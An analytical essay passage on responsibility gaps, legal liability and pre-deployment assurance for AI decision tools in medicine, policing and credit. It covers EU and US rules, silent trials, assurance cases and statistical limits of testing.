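Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four gaps. The culpability gap is the one Matthias described, in which nobody deserves blame. A gap in moral accountability arises when people can't explain their own decisions, such as a doctor who doesn't know why the software reached its diagnosis. A gap in public accountability arises when officials can't explain a decision to citizens because a private supplier's engineers made the important choices. A gap in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, arises when engineers or managers don't know they have this duty or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it. These gaps can arise without machine learning, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a fixed rule.

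A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A compensation fund would pay the patient's family without finding anyone at fault, but nobody would have to explain the error or prevent the next one. Software that explains its output might help a doctor account for her diagnosis, but not the nurse if the explanation came only after the harm.

Some philosophers think the culpability gap is tolerable. Simpson and Müller pointed out in 2016 that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even when their builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that people still dispute what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers shouldn't settle this alone. They want every important action of a system to trace back to at least one person who understands the system's limits and knows she may have to answer for what it does.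 A manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough is to blame for that decision, even if she could not have foreseen the particular crash.

The same reply applies to anyone who installs software that gives no competence signal. In *Ewert*, the Canadian prison case, the court likewise faulted the prison service for not investigating its tools. But the reply has limits, because a hospital that buys a model as an online service may be unable to discover some faults, and refusing to use software also harms patients if there is no pathologist to do the work instead. It seems fair to ask whether the hospital demanded test results for patients like its own, used the software only on those patients, and told staff where its validated range ended. If it did, there may be nobody to blame for an unforeseeable error, even though the victim deserves compensation.

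### The person nearest the accident

Blame often goes to the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

Her examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it brought the reading back into the accepted range and set off the warning again. The warning system failed outside its valid range and discouraged the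 pilots from doing what would have saved them.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so the failure here could officially be attributed only to the pilot.

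Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Because of a software error, the display indicated that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered another. They had no way of knowing about the overdoses except from patients who felt pain, and the manufacturer was blamed. The timing may also have helped the technicians avoid blame, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault.

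An operator who had no warning may therefore escape blame more easily than one who had a confusing warning. A few famous accidents can't prove this, but the possibility suggests a danger in competence signals, because a supplier could add a vague caution to every output and cite it after an accident. A signal fairly shifts responsibility to the person receiving it only if that person has the time, skill and authority to act on it.

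### When oversight becomes an excuse

Many laws try to prevent such accidents by requiring a person to oversee the software. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for. In London, for example, police judged three times as many live face recognition matches to be correct as actually were. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention.

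The requirement can then cause harm, because an agency can adopt a poor tool on the grounds that an official is supposed to catch its errors, and blame that official when she doesn't. Green finds the same weakness in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin sentencing case. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the risk scores. But risk scores are useful only if they change some sentences, and in that case they need to be reliable.

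Green's argument about the excuse is more convincing than his argument about the people doing the overseeing. He cites a study in which staff using a child-welfare tool overrode many of its errors, and much of his other evidence comes from experiments with earlier systems. Oversight can work when the overseer has information that the software lacks, but a silent failure is the worst case for it because nothing prompts her to use that information. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which the next section covers.

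### One wrongful arrest, from supplier to suspect

Green discusses the arrest of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly accused of stealing watches. The facial recognition software came from DataWorks Plus, which used algorithms from two other firms. DataWorks told the *New York Times* in 2020 that it did not formally measure its systems' accuracy or bias. It could have run such tests and marked candidates whose scores were too low to be worth pursuing.

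The police leadership chose to use the technology in a city where most residents are Black, despite public opposition and evidence that such software was less accurate on Black faces. After the arrest, the police chief put the software's error rate at 96%. He may not have known the figure beforehand, but the force could have worked it out from its earlier searches. It could also have banned arrests that relied on a match and a photo lineup, as it later agreed to do in the settlement.

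The detective could have stopped the arrest more easily than anyone else involved. He knew that the picture was dim. The report naming Williams carried a printed warning that it was not a positive identification, although every such report carried the same warning. He could have checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. Instead, police showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who had seen only the shop's video.

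Williams did not know about the search until police arrested him. He held the shop's picture next to his face and told the officers it wasn't him, but he could not make them release him.

Afterwards the three technology companies blamed the investigation, and so did the police chief, who said face recognition had not failed. The force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the suppliers bear more of the responsibility. But the detective was also at fault, since he had a warning and an easy way to check. His carelessness doesn't excuse a supplier that didn't measure its product's accuracy, or a force whose rules allowed one careless investigation to put a man in jail.

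### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability lets a victim claim against a manufacturer without proving carelessness. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A new EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, applies these rules to software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the directive treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

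A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. No screening software finds every cancer, so one missed tumour doesn't prove a defect. A patient might argue instead that the software was defective because it didn't warn that her scan was outside its validated range. The directive doesn't specifically require such a warning, so courts will have to decide how much warning people are entitled to expect. Courts can also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains.

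Patients rarely have the documents they would need to prove such a claim. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can make the same presumption after an obvious malfunction, but that is little help when the failure is silent. A more useful rule applies when a case is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove. If she shows that a defect is likely, the court can presume that it existed.

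Manufacturers can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has restricted this defence. A supplier might use it when a program fails on a kind of case that nobody had foreseen. The supplier would have more trouble using it if the program misread a child's X-ray and had never been tested on children.

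The directive helps patients much more than borrowers or suspects. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone wrongly refused a loan has no claim under it. It is also aimed at manufacturers and sellers, so a hospital that misused a sound product would normally face a negligence claim instead. The EU had planned a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

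The 1985 rules still apply to older software, because the new rules cover only products that suppliers put on the market or into service after the deadline. A substantial update may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. That could affect many AI products, since suppliers often update them.

National laws are behind schedule. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted one, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, although its government said it would be on time, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, goes further by giving people harmed by AI systems specific disclosure rules and a presumption that the system caused the harm,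 according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product.

### When a score counts as the decision

EU data law gives borrowers some protection by restricting decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect someone. In one case, a lender refused an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. The applicant brought a case against SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

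Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation from either company, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the bureau wouldn't have had to. The ruling also limits the excuse that Green describes, because the rules can now cover the bureau's score even when a loan officer signs the decision. But the ruling doesn't cover lenders that give a score only modest weight, and an applicant may struggle to find out how much weight it had.

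A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had actually used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

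Like the refusal letters that American lenders send, such an explanation needn't include how unreliable the score is for people with short credit histories.

### Negligence and AI advice

Claims against doctors and hospitals are usually for negligence, meaning the defendant took less care than the law requires and so caused harm. An English doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. Courts in most American states ask what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. There is little case law on AI advice, so lawyers mostly reason from these general standards.

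Following the software's advice is not a defence if a competent doctor would have seen that it was wrong. Overriding correct advice is not automatically negligent, because a competent doctor might have done the same. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that American law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, because a doctor who gives standard care is usually not liable, whatever the software recommended. That could change once using the software becomes part of standard care.

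If a diagnostic tool gave no warning that it might be wrong, a patient suing her doctor would have to show that a competent doctor would have doubted the output anyway. She may have a better claim against the hospital for buying the tool without testing it on its own patients, or for ignoring reports that it missed cases. In Britain the hospital would normally pay damages for a nurse's negligence as well as its own, so a nurse has more reason to worry about her career than about paying damages herself.

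American juries may not reason as these rules suggest. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,334 adults, who read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and was being sued. Five versions of the story varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether the reader learned its error rate. The results appear in a summary by AZmed, a company that sells radiology software:

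| Share who found the radiologist liable | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI had found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI had also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. In the silent failure described in the second row of the table, at least half of the participants still blamed the radiologist despite the AI's mistake.

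Disclosing the AI's error rate changed verdicts. When participants learned that half of the abnormalities the AI flagged were false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist for ignoring a correctly flagged brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. That is reasonable, because a doctor has better grounds for rejecting a flag that is often wrong. But that rate is an average for the product. If the AI also rated its reliability on each scan, jurors might judge a radiologist more harshly for rejecting a flag marked as highly reliable.

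How a radiologist works may also matter. In a follow-up experiment published in 2026, nearly 75% of participants found that a radiologist had failed in his duty if he had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if he had reviewed it twice. The AI had found the abnormality in both versions. AJMC (2026), a medical news site, notes that nobody knows whether a second review would also help when the AI misses the abnormality. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, so the differences between versions are more informative than the percentages themselves, which are poor predictions of actual verdicts.

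### Records that make an inquiry possible

Suppose the patient with sepsis dies and her family asks what went wrong. To answer, the hospital needs a record of what data the software received, including which test results were missing or late. It also needs the software version, the alert threshold, the score with any confidence level or warning attached, what the nurse saw on the screen and when, and what the nurse did next. If the nurse overrode the software, the record should include the reason.

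These records point to different people. If a blood test arrived late, the fault may lie with whoever maintains the hospital's data connections. If the data were complete and the same version gives the same low score again, the inquiry can ask whether the supplier or the hospital knew that the model missed such patients. If the software produced a warning that the screen didn't display, whoever set up the display must answer for it. If the nurse saw the warning and dismissed it, the decision was hers, though an inquiry should also count how many false alarms she had handled that night.

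The software version is easy to overlook. Vara updated its software ten times during the German breast-screening study, so an investigator who tested the latest version might not be testing the one that read the scan. A chatbot can answer the same question differently even when its version hasn't changed, so the hospital has to keep the original question and answer.

An inquiry needs test results and logs from other patients to find out whether anyone had noticed the problem before, because the records of one case can't show that. Under Germany's draft law on product liability, a court could order a company to disclose testing and monitoring data, and even to compile documents that don't exist, according to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*. Italy's decree requires a documented human review before police can rely on an AI output in decisions that affect individuals.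 Such a rule would be useful in the United States, where some officers leave their use of face recognition out of their notes.

Detailed records can also make doctors too cautious. If a radiologist rejects a correct flag, the log becomes evidence against her, and the juror experiment suggests it would be damaging. She may then start accepting flags she doubts. A hospital can reduce this pressure by recording her own reading before she sees the software's output, and her reason if she later disagrees with it. An inquiry can then judge her reasoning as well as the result.

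## What could be required before such a system is used

Good records help only after harm has occurred, but a regulator or a careful hospital could also require evidence before anyone uses a system. Engineers who build nuclear plants and aircraft present such evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and mentions later uses in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

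An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as material that establishes facts, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two. Suppose the claim is that a program works on one hospital's X-rays, and the evidence is that it found 95% of tumours in X-rays from another. The argument must then be that the two hospitals' X-rays are alike. Writing this argument down makes it clear that the similarity still needs to be checked.

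### An assurance case for a chest X-ray tool

Suppose a hospital takes 400 chest X-rays a day and wants software to clear the normal ones, so that no radiologist has to read them (the figures in this example are invented). The hospital's main claim is that the software can do this safely for adults who stand for their X-ray at one of the hospital's two fixed machines. "Safely" means that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cleared images show a serious disease. Six smaller claims support the main one.

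The first requirement could be that the hospital knows which patients and X-ray machines the system has been validated for, and can tell when a case falls outside that range. In this example, the range excludes children and patients who are X-rayed with a portable machine because they are too ill to stand. The hospital could show that it meets the requirement by comparing a list of the patients and machines in the validation tests with a year of its own X-rays. Of its 400 daily images, 120 are outside the range and go straight to a radiologist.

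The second claim is that the software is accurate inside that range. The evidence is that radiologists found no serious disease in 3,000 of this hospital's images that the software would have cleared.

The third requirement is that the hospital can detect cases outside the range. Checking the patient's age and the machine's identity will catch most of them, unless a technician enters the wrong details. These checks won't catch an adult whose disease was missing from the training data, so the hospital also needs an out-of-distribution detector. The hospital can test the detector on 100 images of each kind of unfamiliar case it expects and report each result separately. It also needs to know how many ordinary images the detector refers by mistake. If the detector wrongly refers 5% of the 280 in-range images each day, that adds 14 referrals a day.

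The fourth claim is that enough people are available to read whatever the software doesn't clear. If the software also finds 100 images suspicious, it clears 166 and leaves 234 for radiologists, who need 11.7 hours a day to read them at three minutes each. The evidence for the claim is a staff rota that provides those hours. If somebody switches the software off, the radiologists need 20 hours a day, so a hospital that has cut its staff to match the lower figure can no longer stop the software safely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that stopping a robot immediately can be dangerous when it is balancing or carrying a load.

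If human oversight is required, there may not be enough staff to provide it. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture described keeping a human in the AI loop as "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026).

The fifth claim is that monitoring will reveal a decline in the software's accuracy. Suppose radiologists read 20 randomly chosen cleared images a day. If the miss rate rises to 1 in 100 cleared images, they will find the first miss after five days on average and the third after 15. By then the software will have cleared about 2,500 images, around 25 of them wrongly. A larger sample would reveal the problem sooner but save less of the radiologists' time.

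The last claim is that a named person will stop the software when it crosses a limit set in advance, such as three misses in 1,000 sampled images. With that limit, a batch of 1,000 has about an 8% chance of triggering a needless stop if the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, and an over 99% chance of triggering a stop if the rate is 1 in 100. The hospital should also suspend the software when the supplier changes the model, because the evidence is about the old version. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may update models without notice, so the contract should require notice.

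The full document may be very long. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends a short statement for users that explains why the system is safe, and where and how to use it. For this hospital, one page could list the excluded patients and the person to call when something looks wrong.

### What a test can prove

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

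(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system handles 3,000 test cases without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, because a system with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1 in 630, so a hospital claiming a rate below 1 in 1,000 would need to test more cases.

The limit is much weaker for small groups. If 5% of the patients have had lung surgery, the test includes 150 of them, and finding no failures in that group supports a failure rate below about 2%. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000 without seeking out such patients, the hospital would need 60,000 cases in total. The test includes no children, so it puts no limit on the failure rate for children.

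The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 images came from 1,000 patients with three X-rays each, and the software tended to make the same mistake on all three, the limit could be close to 3 in 1,000. The radiologists who found no failures can miss disease too, so the hospital should also check whether any of the cleared patients were later diagnosed.

A supplier can make a test look stronger than it is by counting the wrong cases. Suppose software makes no errors on 3,000 X-rays, of which 90 show a collapsed lung. This result supports only the claim that the software misses fewer than 3.3% of collapsed lungs, because the other 2,910 images could not have revealed a miss.

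An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is not obviously good enough either. At 166 cleared images a day, it allows about 60 missed diseases a year at this hospital alone. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many the radiologists miss now. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that minor risks can become intolerable when a system spreads widely. They also mention that engineers require much lower rates for critical aircraft systems, such as one failure in a billion hours. Supporting that rate by testing alone would take 3 billion hours (more than 340,000 years) without a failure.

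### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but the people making decisions don't see its output. This tests the system on the cases it would handle in use, with the hospital's own machines, patients and data connections. The British trial that exposed the wrong threshold in Google's mammography software was a silent trial.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) describe a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but only 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUROC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. If the hospital had relied on the development result, doctors would have received useless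 predictions with nothing to mark them as unreliable.

The X-ray hospital could collect 3,000 cleared images in 18 days, but it would need about a year to collect the 60,000 that give a tight limit for patients who have had lung surgery. A short trial in summer would also miss the winter's flu cases. The hospital has to decide beforehand what happens if the software, running silently, finds a tumour that the radiologist missed. Someone not involved in the patient's care could review such disagreements within a few days and tell the doctor, although the software's findings would then sometimes affect care during the trial.

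A silent trial also can't show how people will react to the output, such as whether radiologists would become careless after seeing the word "clear", because they don't see the output during the trial. The hospital still needs a second trial in which staff use the software and someone checks their decisions.

### When no reliable signal exists

If the hospital's detector fails its test, or the supplier doesn't offer a detector, the simplest substitute is to use the system only for patients whose records show that they are in the validated range. This costs little and is easy to test, but it catches only differences that appear in the record. It also denies any benefit to the excluded patients, in this example children and the very ill, who may need a fast answer most.

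A second option is a simple, independent guard that can override the main system. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which the United States will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. It uses a simple sensor, such as radar, and equations of how a car moves, so engineers can analyse it more thoroughly than a neural network. They can do this only for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. The guard may brake needlessly or cause a rear-end collision, and it doesn't protect against other dangers.

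A hospital could put a similar guard on a sepsis model. A nurse would check any patient whose pulse, breathing rate or blood pressure crossed a fixed limit, whatever the model estimated. This would add alarms on a ward that may already have too many. Guards work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A program can easily check that a drug dose is below the maximum for the patient's weight, but checking that a lung is healthy is as hard as reading the X-ray.

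A second reader can do that harder job, but if a radiologist also reads all 400 images, the hospital saves no reading time. The hospital also cannot assume that the radiologist and the software make independent errors. If each misses 10% of tumours, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same tumours. Bloomfield and Rushby say that combining different systems generally improves reliability, but that it is hard to show how much it helps in a particular case.

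A hospital could also use diagnostic software only for decisions that somebody can reverse in time. The software might move suspicious images to the front of the queue while a radiologist still reads every one. A lender could let a model approve small loans but send every proposed refusal to a loan officer, and police could use a face match to decide whose alibi to check but not whom to arrest. These uses save less work, and the decisions are reversible only if the human check happens soon. A patient whose X-ray goes to the back of a three-week queue may lose her chance of early treatment.

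The remaining option is not to use the system, but this also harms people if the system is better than current practice. If software caused the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women in the German breast-screening study, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find 100 fewer cancers for each year it waited, though some of these might never have become dangerous. Nobody would notice this harm at the time either, because nobody could tell which missed cancers the software would have found.

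A tool without a signal can therefore still be worth using. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 10 of every 1,000 patients, and software misses it in 5 per 1,000 inside its validated range and 50 per 1,000 outside. If q is the share of patients outside the range, the software misses fewer than the doctors when:

5(1 − q) + 50q < 10

This is true when q is below 11%. But the software would then help the majority while giving worse care to the minority outside its range, who might always be the same kind of patient. A hospital that could recognise even some of those patients should send them to a doctor instead.

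### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores individuals' creditworthiness or ranks emergency calls, many police tools, and AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. The Act does not list weather forecasting as high-risk.

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the company that provides the system must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. One measure could be the share of unfamiliar cases that the system detects, but the article doesn't specifically require it, and the company could choose average accuracy instead. Article 13 requires instructions that state the tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

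Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, comes closest to requiring that a system signal when a case is beyond its competence. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware of automation bias. It is hard to see how they could notice a failure that gives no outward sign without such a signal. A provider could argue that a manual and a training course are enough, and the article requires no test of how many errors the overseers catch. It also requires two people to confirm a remote face recognition match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt the police.

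Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and lists backups or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. It doesn't require calibrated confidence or abstention. Like the device labels, bank guidance and proposed Rule 707 in earlier sections, these articles mostly concern the system as a whole rather than individual cases.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Most systems on the market before their deadline stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

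### US federal agencies

OMB, the White House budget office, regulates federal agencies' own use of AI through memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. Its strictest rules apply when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI meets this test when it is used to diagnose patients, identify suspects, assess defendants for bail, or decide on federal loans, among other uses. The memorandum excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt.

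Before an agency uses such a system, it must run tests that reflect expected real-world results and write an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer inside the agency must examine. The agency must then watch for changes in the system or the way people use it, train staff to interpret the output, and offer appeals where appropriate. An agency without access to the model can test it by sending it queries, but the separation theorem shows that good results on a fixed set of cases can't rule out every hidden fault. If a use doesn't comply with the requirements, the agency must safely discontinue it.

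The memorandum requires agencies to have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable". This is its nearest equivalent to requiring a system to signal that a case is beyond its competence. The minimum practices don't mention confidence scores, abstention or the detection of unfamiliar cases. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work.

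Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the required entries for its 90 high-impact uses, which include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast examinations. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not published an update.

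Homeland Security's updated AI inventory came months late and covered more than 50 high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department's border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the earlier entries about the tool's risks. The department said it downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud because the output was not a principal basis for any decision. Police forces similarly describe a face match as only a lead, yet some have arrested people on little other evidence.

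Other agencies have also had trouble deciding what counts as high-impact. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans, had reported no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The government's personnel office has advised in a memo that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

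Audits have also found gaps in documentation. Executive Gov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that an inspector general examined five high-impact AI uses at the IRS and found no impact assessment for two of them and no records of data-quality testing for four. Jamison (2026), in *OIG Finds Cybersecurity, Governance Gaps in USDA AI Systems*, reports that the Department of Agriculture missed the deadline for its minimum safeguards. All this evidence concerns documents, and even a complete set of entries, like that of Veterans Affairs, does not show how often the tools fail or whether staff would notice.

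### Can an assurance case be trusted?

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on safety-critical software for decades, support assurance cases but warn that AI assurance may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims. They say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. When software has contributed to an accident, they say, the requirements themselves were wrong, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the failure of a single sensor.

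The X-ray hospital could make the same kind of mistake. Its software might meet the target of 1 in 1,000 while ward doctors take "clear" to mean that a patient has no blood clot in the lung, even though an X-ray often can't show one. None of the six claims covers that misunderstanding, so testing against them wouldn't reveal it. Someone has to ask the ward doctors what they would do with a clear result.

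Bloomfield and Rushby also think that testing a model from the outside gives very little confidence, and prefer to surround it with guards or different backup systems. Their view of testing seems too harsh for a modest claim about standing adults at one hospital, which 3,000 good cases can support, but it is fair when someone uses a few thousand tests to promise that a general-purpose chatbot will almost never fail.

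Another objection is that people write assurance cases to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Feakins and colleagues call this problem "paper safety" and argue that safety work should start with the design and continue until the system is retired. A hospital that buys finished software can't go back to the design stage, but it can ask which dangers the supplier considered and what the supplier changed as a result.

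Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. They recommend writing doubts, which they call defeaters, into the assurance case. Each doubt needs an answer, or the person responsible has to accept it openly as a remaining risk. They also ask how much each piece of evidence should change a sceptic's mind, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well.

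One silent trial on the hospital's own patients may be stronger evidence that the software will work there than many tests by the supplier. In an invented example, the hospital initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the software will work on its patients. A good result on the supplier's own test images has a 99% chance of occurring if the software will work at this hospital and a 90% chance if it won't, so it raises the hospital's confidence only to 52%. A good result in a silent trial has a 90% chance of occurring if the software will work there and a 10% chance if it won't, so it raises the hospital's confidence from 50% to 90%.

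These remedies come from experience with other industries, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't report a trial in which written doubts led to better decisions. A hospital could make a better decision more likely by asking a radiologist who opposes the purchase to write the case against it.

### The open-box dispute

Some people want developers to explain how a model works internally before anyone uses it for serious decisions. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, accept that internal evidence is useful but deny that it should decide the matter. They point out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work. Surgeons pass examinations, practise under supervision and can lose their licences. Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical study with a 53-point gap between detecting hazards in a model's internal activations and its actual output.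 Understanding what a model represents therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act on it. (The same result suggests that a probe might be able to warn doctors about hazards the answer leaves out.)

They would instead require six things of each use of a system: a stated domain, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a responsible party, a way to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing it. Each counts as 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 if not, and the overall result is the lowest of the six:

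VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

Under this rule, high accuracy can't make up for missing monitoring. Konrad and colleagues also grade existing regimes on a rougher scale, as an illustration. Medicine gets a low grade for monitoring because a review of 692 AI devices approved in the United States found plans for a forward-looking study after release in the documents of only 62. Criminal justice gets low grades on four of the six conditions.

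Konrad and colleagues accept that internal evidence is necessary where nothing else can reveal a problem, and object only to making it the test for every system. Their position therefore seems compatible with the argument by Shakhovska and colleagues that a buyer who sees only outputs can't exclude a hidden fault. If the supplier refuses access, the X-ray hospital could record that it couldn't rule out a hidden trigger. Its daily sample would probably reveal a trigger that affected many patients, but not one that affected a few.

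The comparison with surgeons also leaves out that a good surgeon recognises an operation that is beyond her and refers the patient to someone else. None of the six conditions requires a system to do the same. The condition about a stated domain comes closest, because Konrad and colleagues would measure the share of real cases inside the domain, which requires some way to recognise the others. But a hospital could satisfy it with a rough estimate from its records, and a documented detector that rarely works might still count as 1. It would be better to also require measuring how many cases outside the domain the system catches, for each kind of case the hospital expects.
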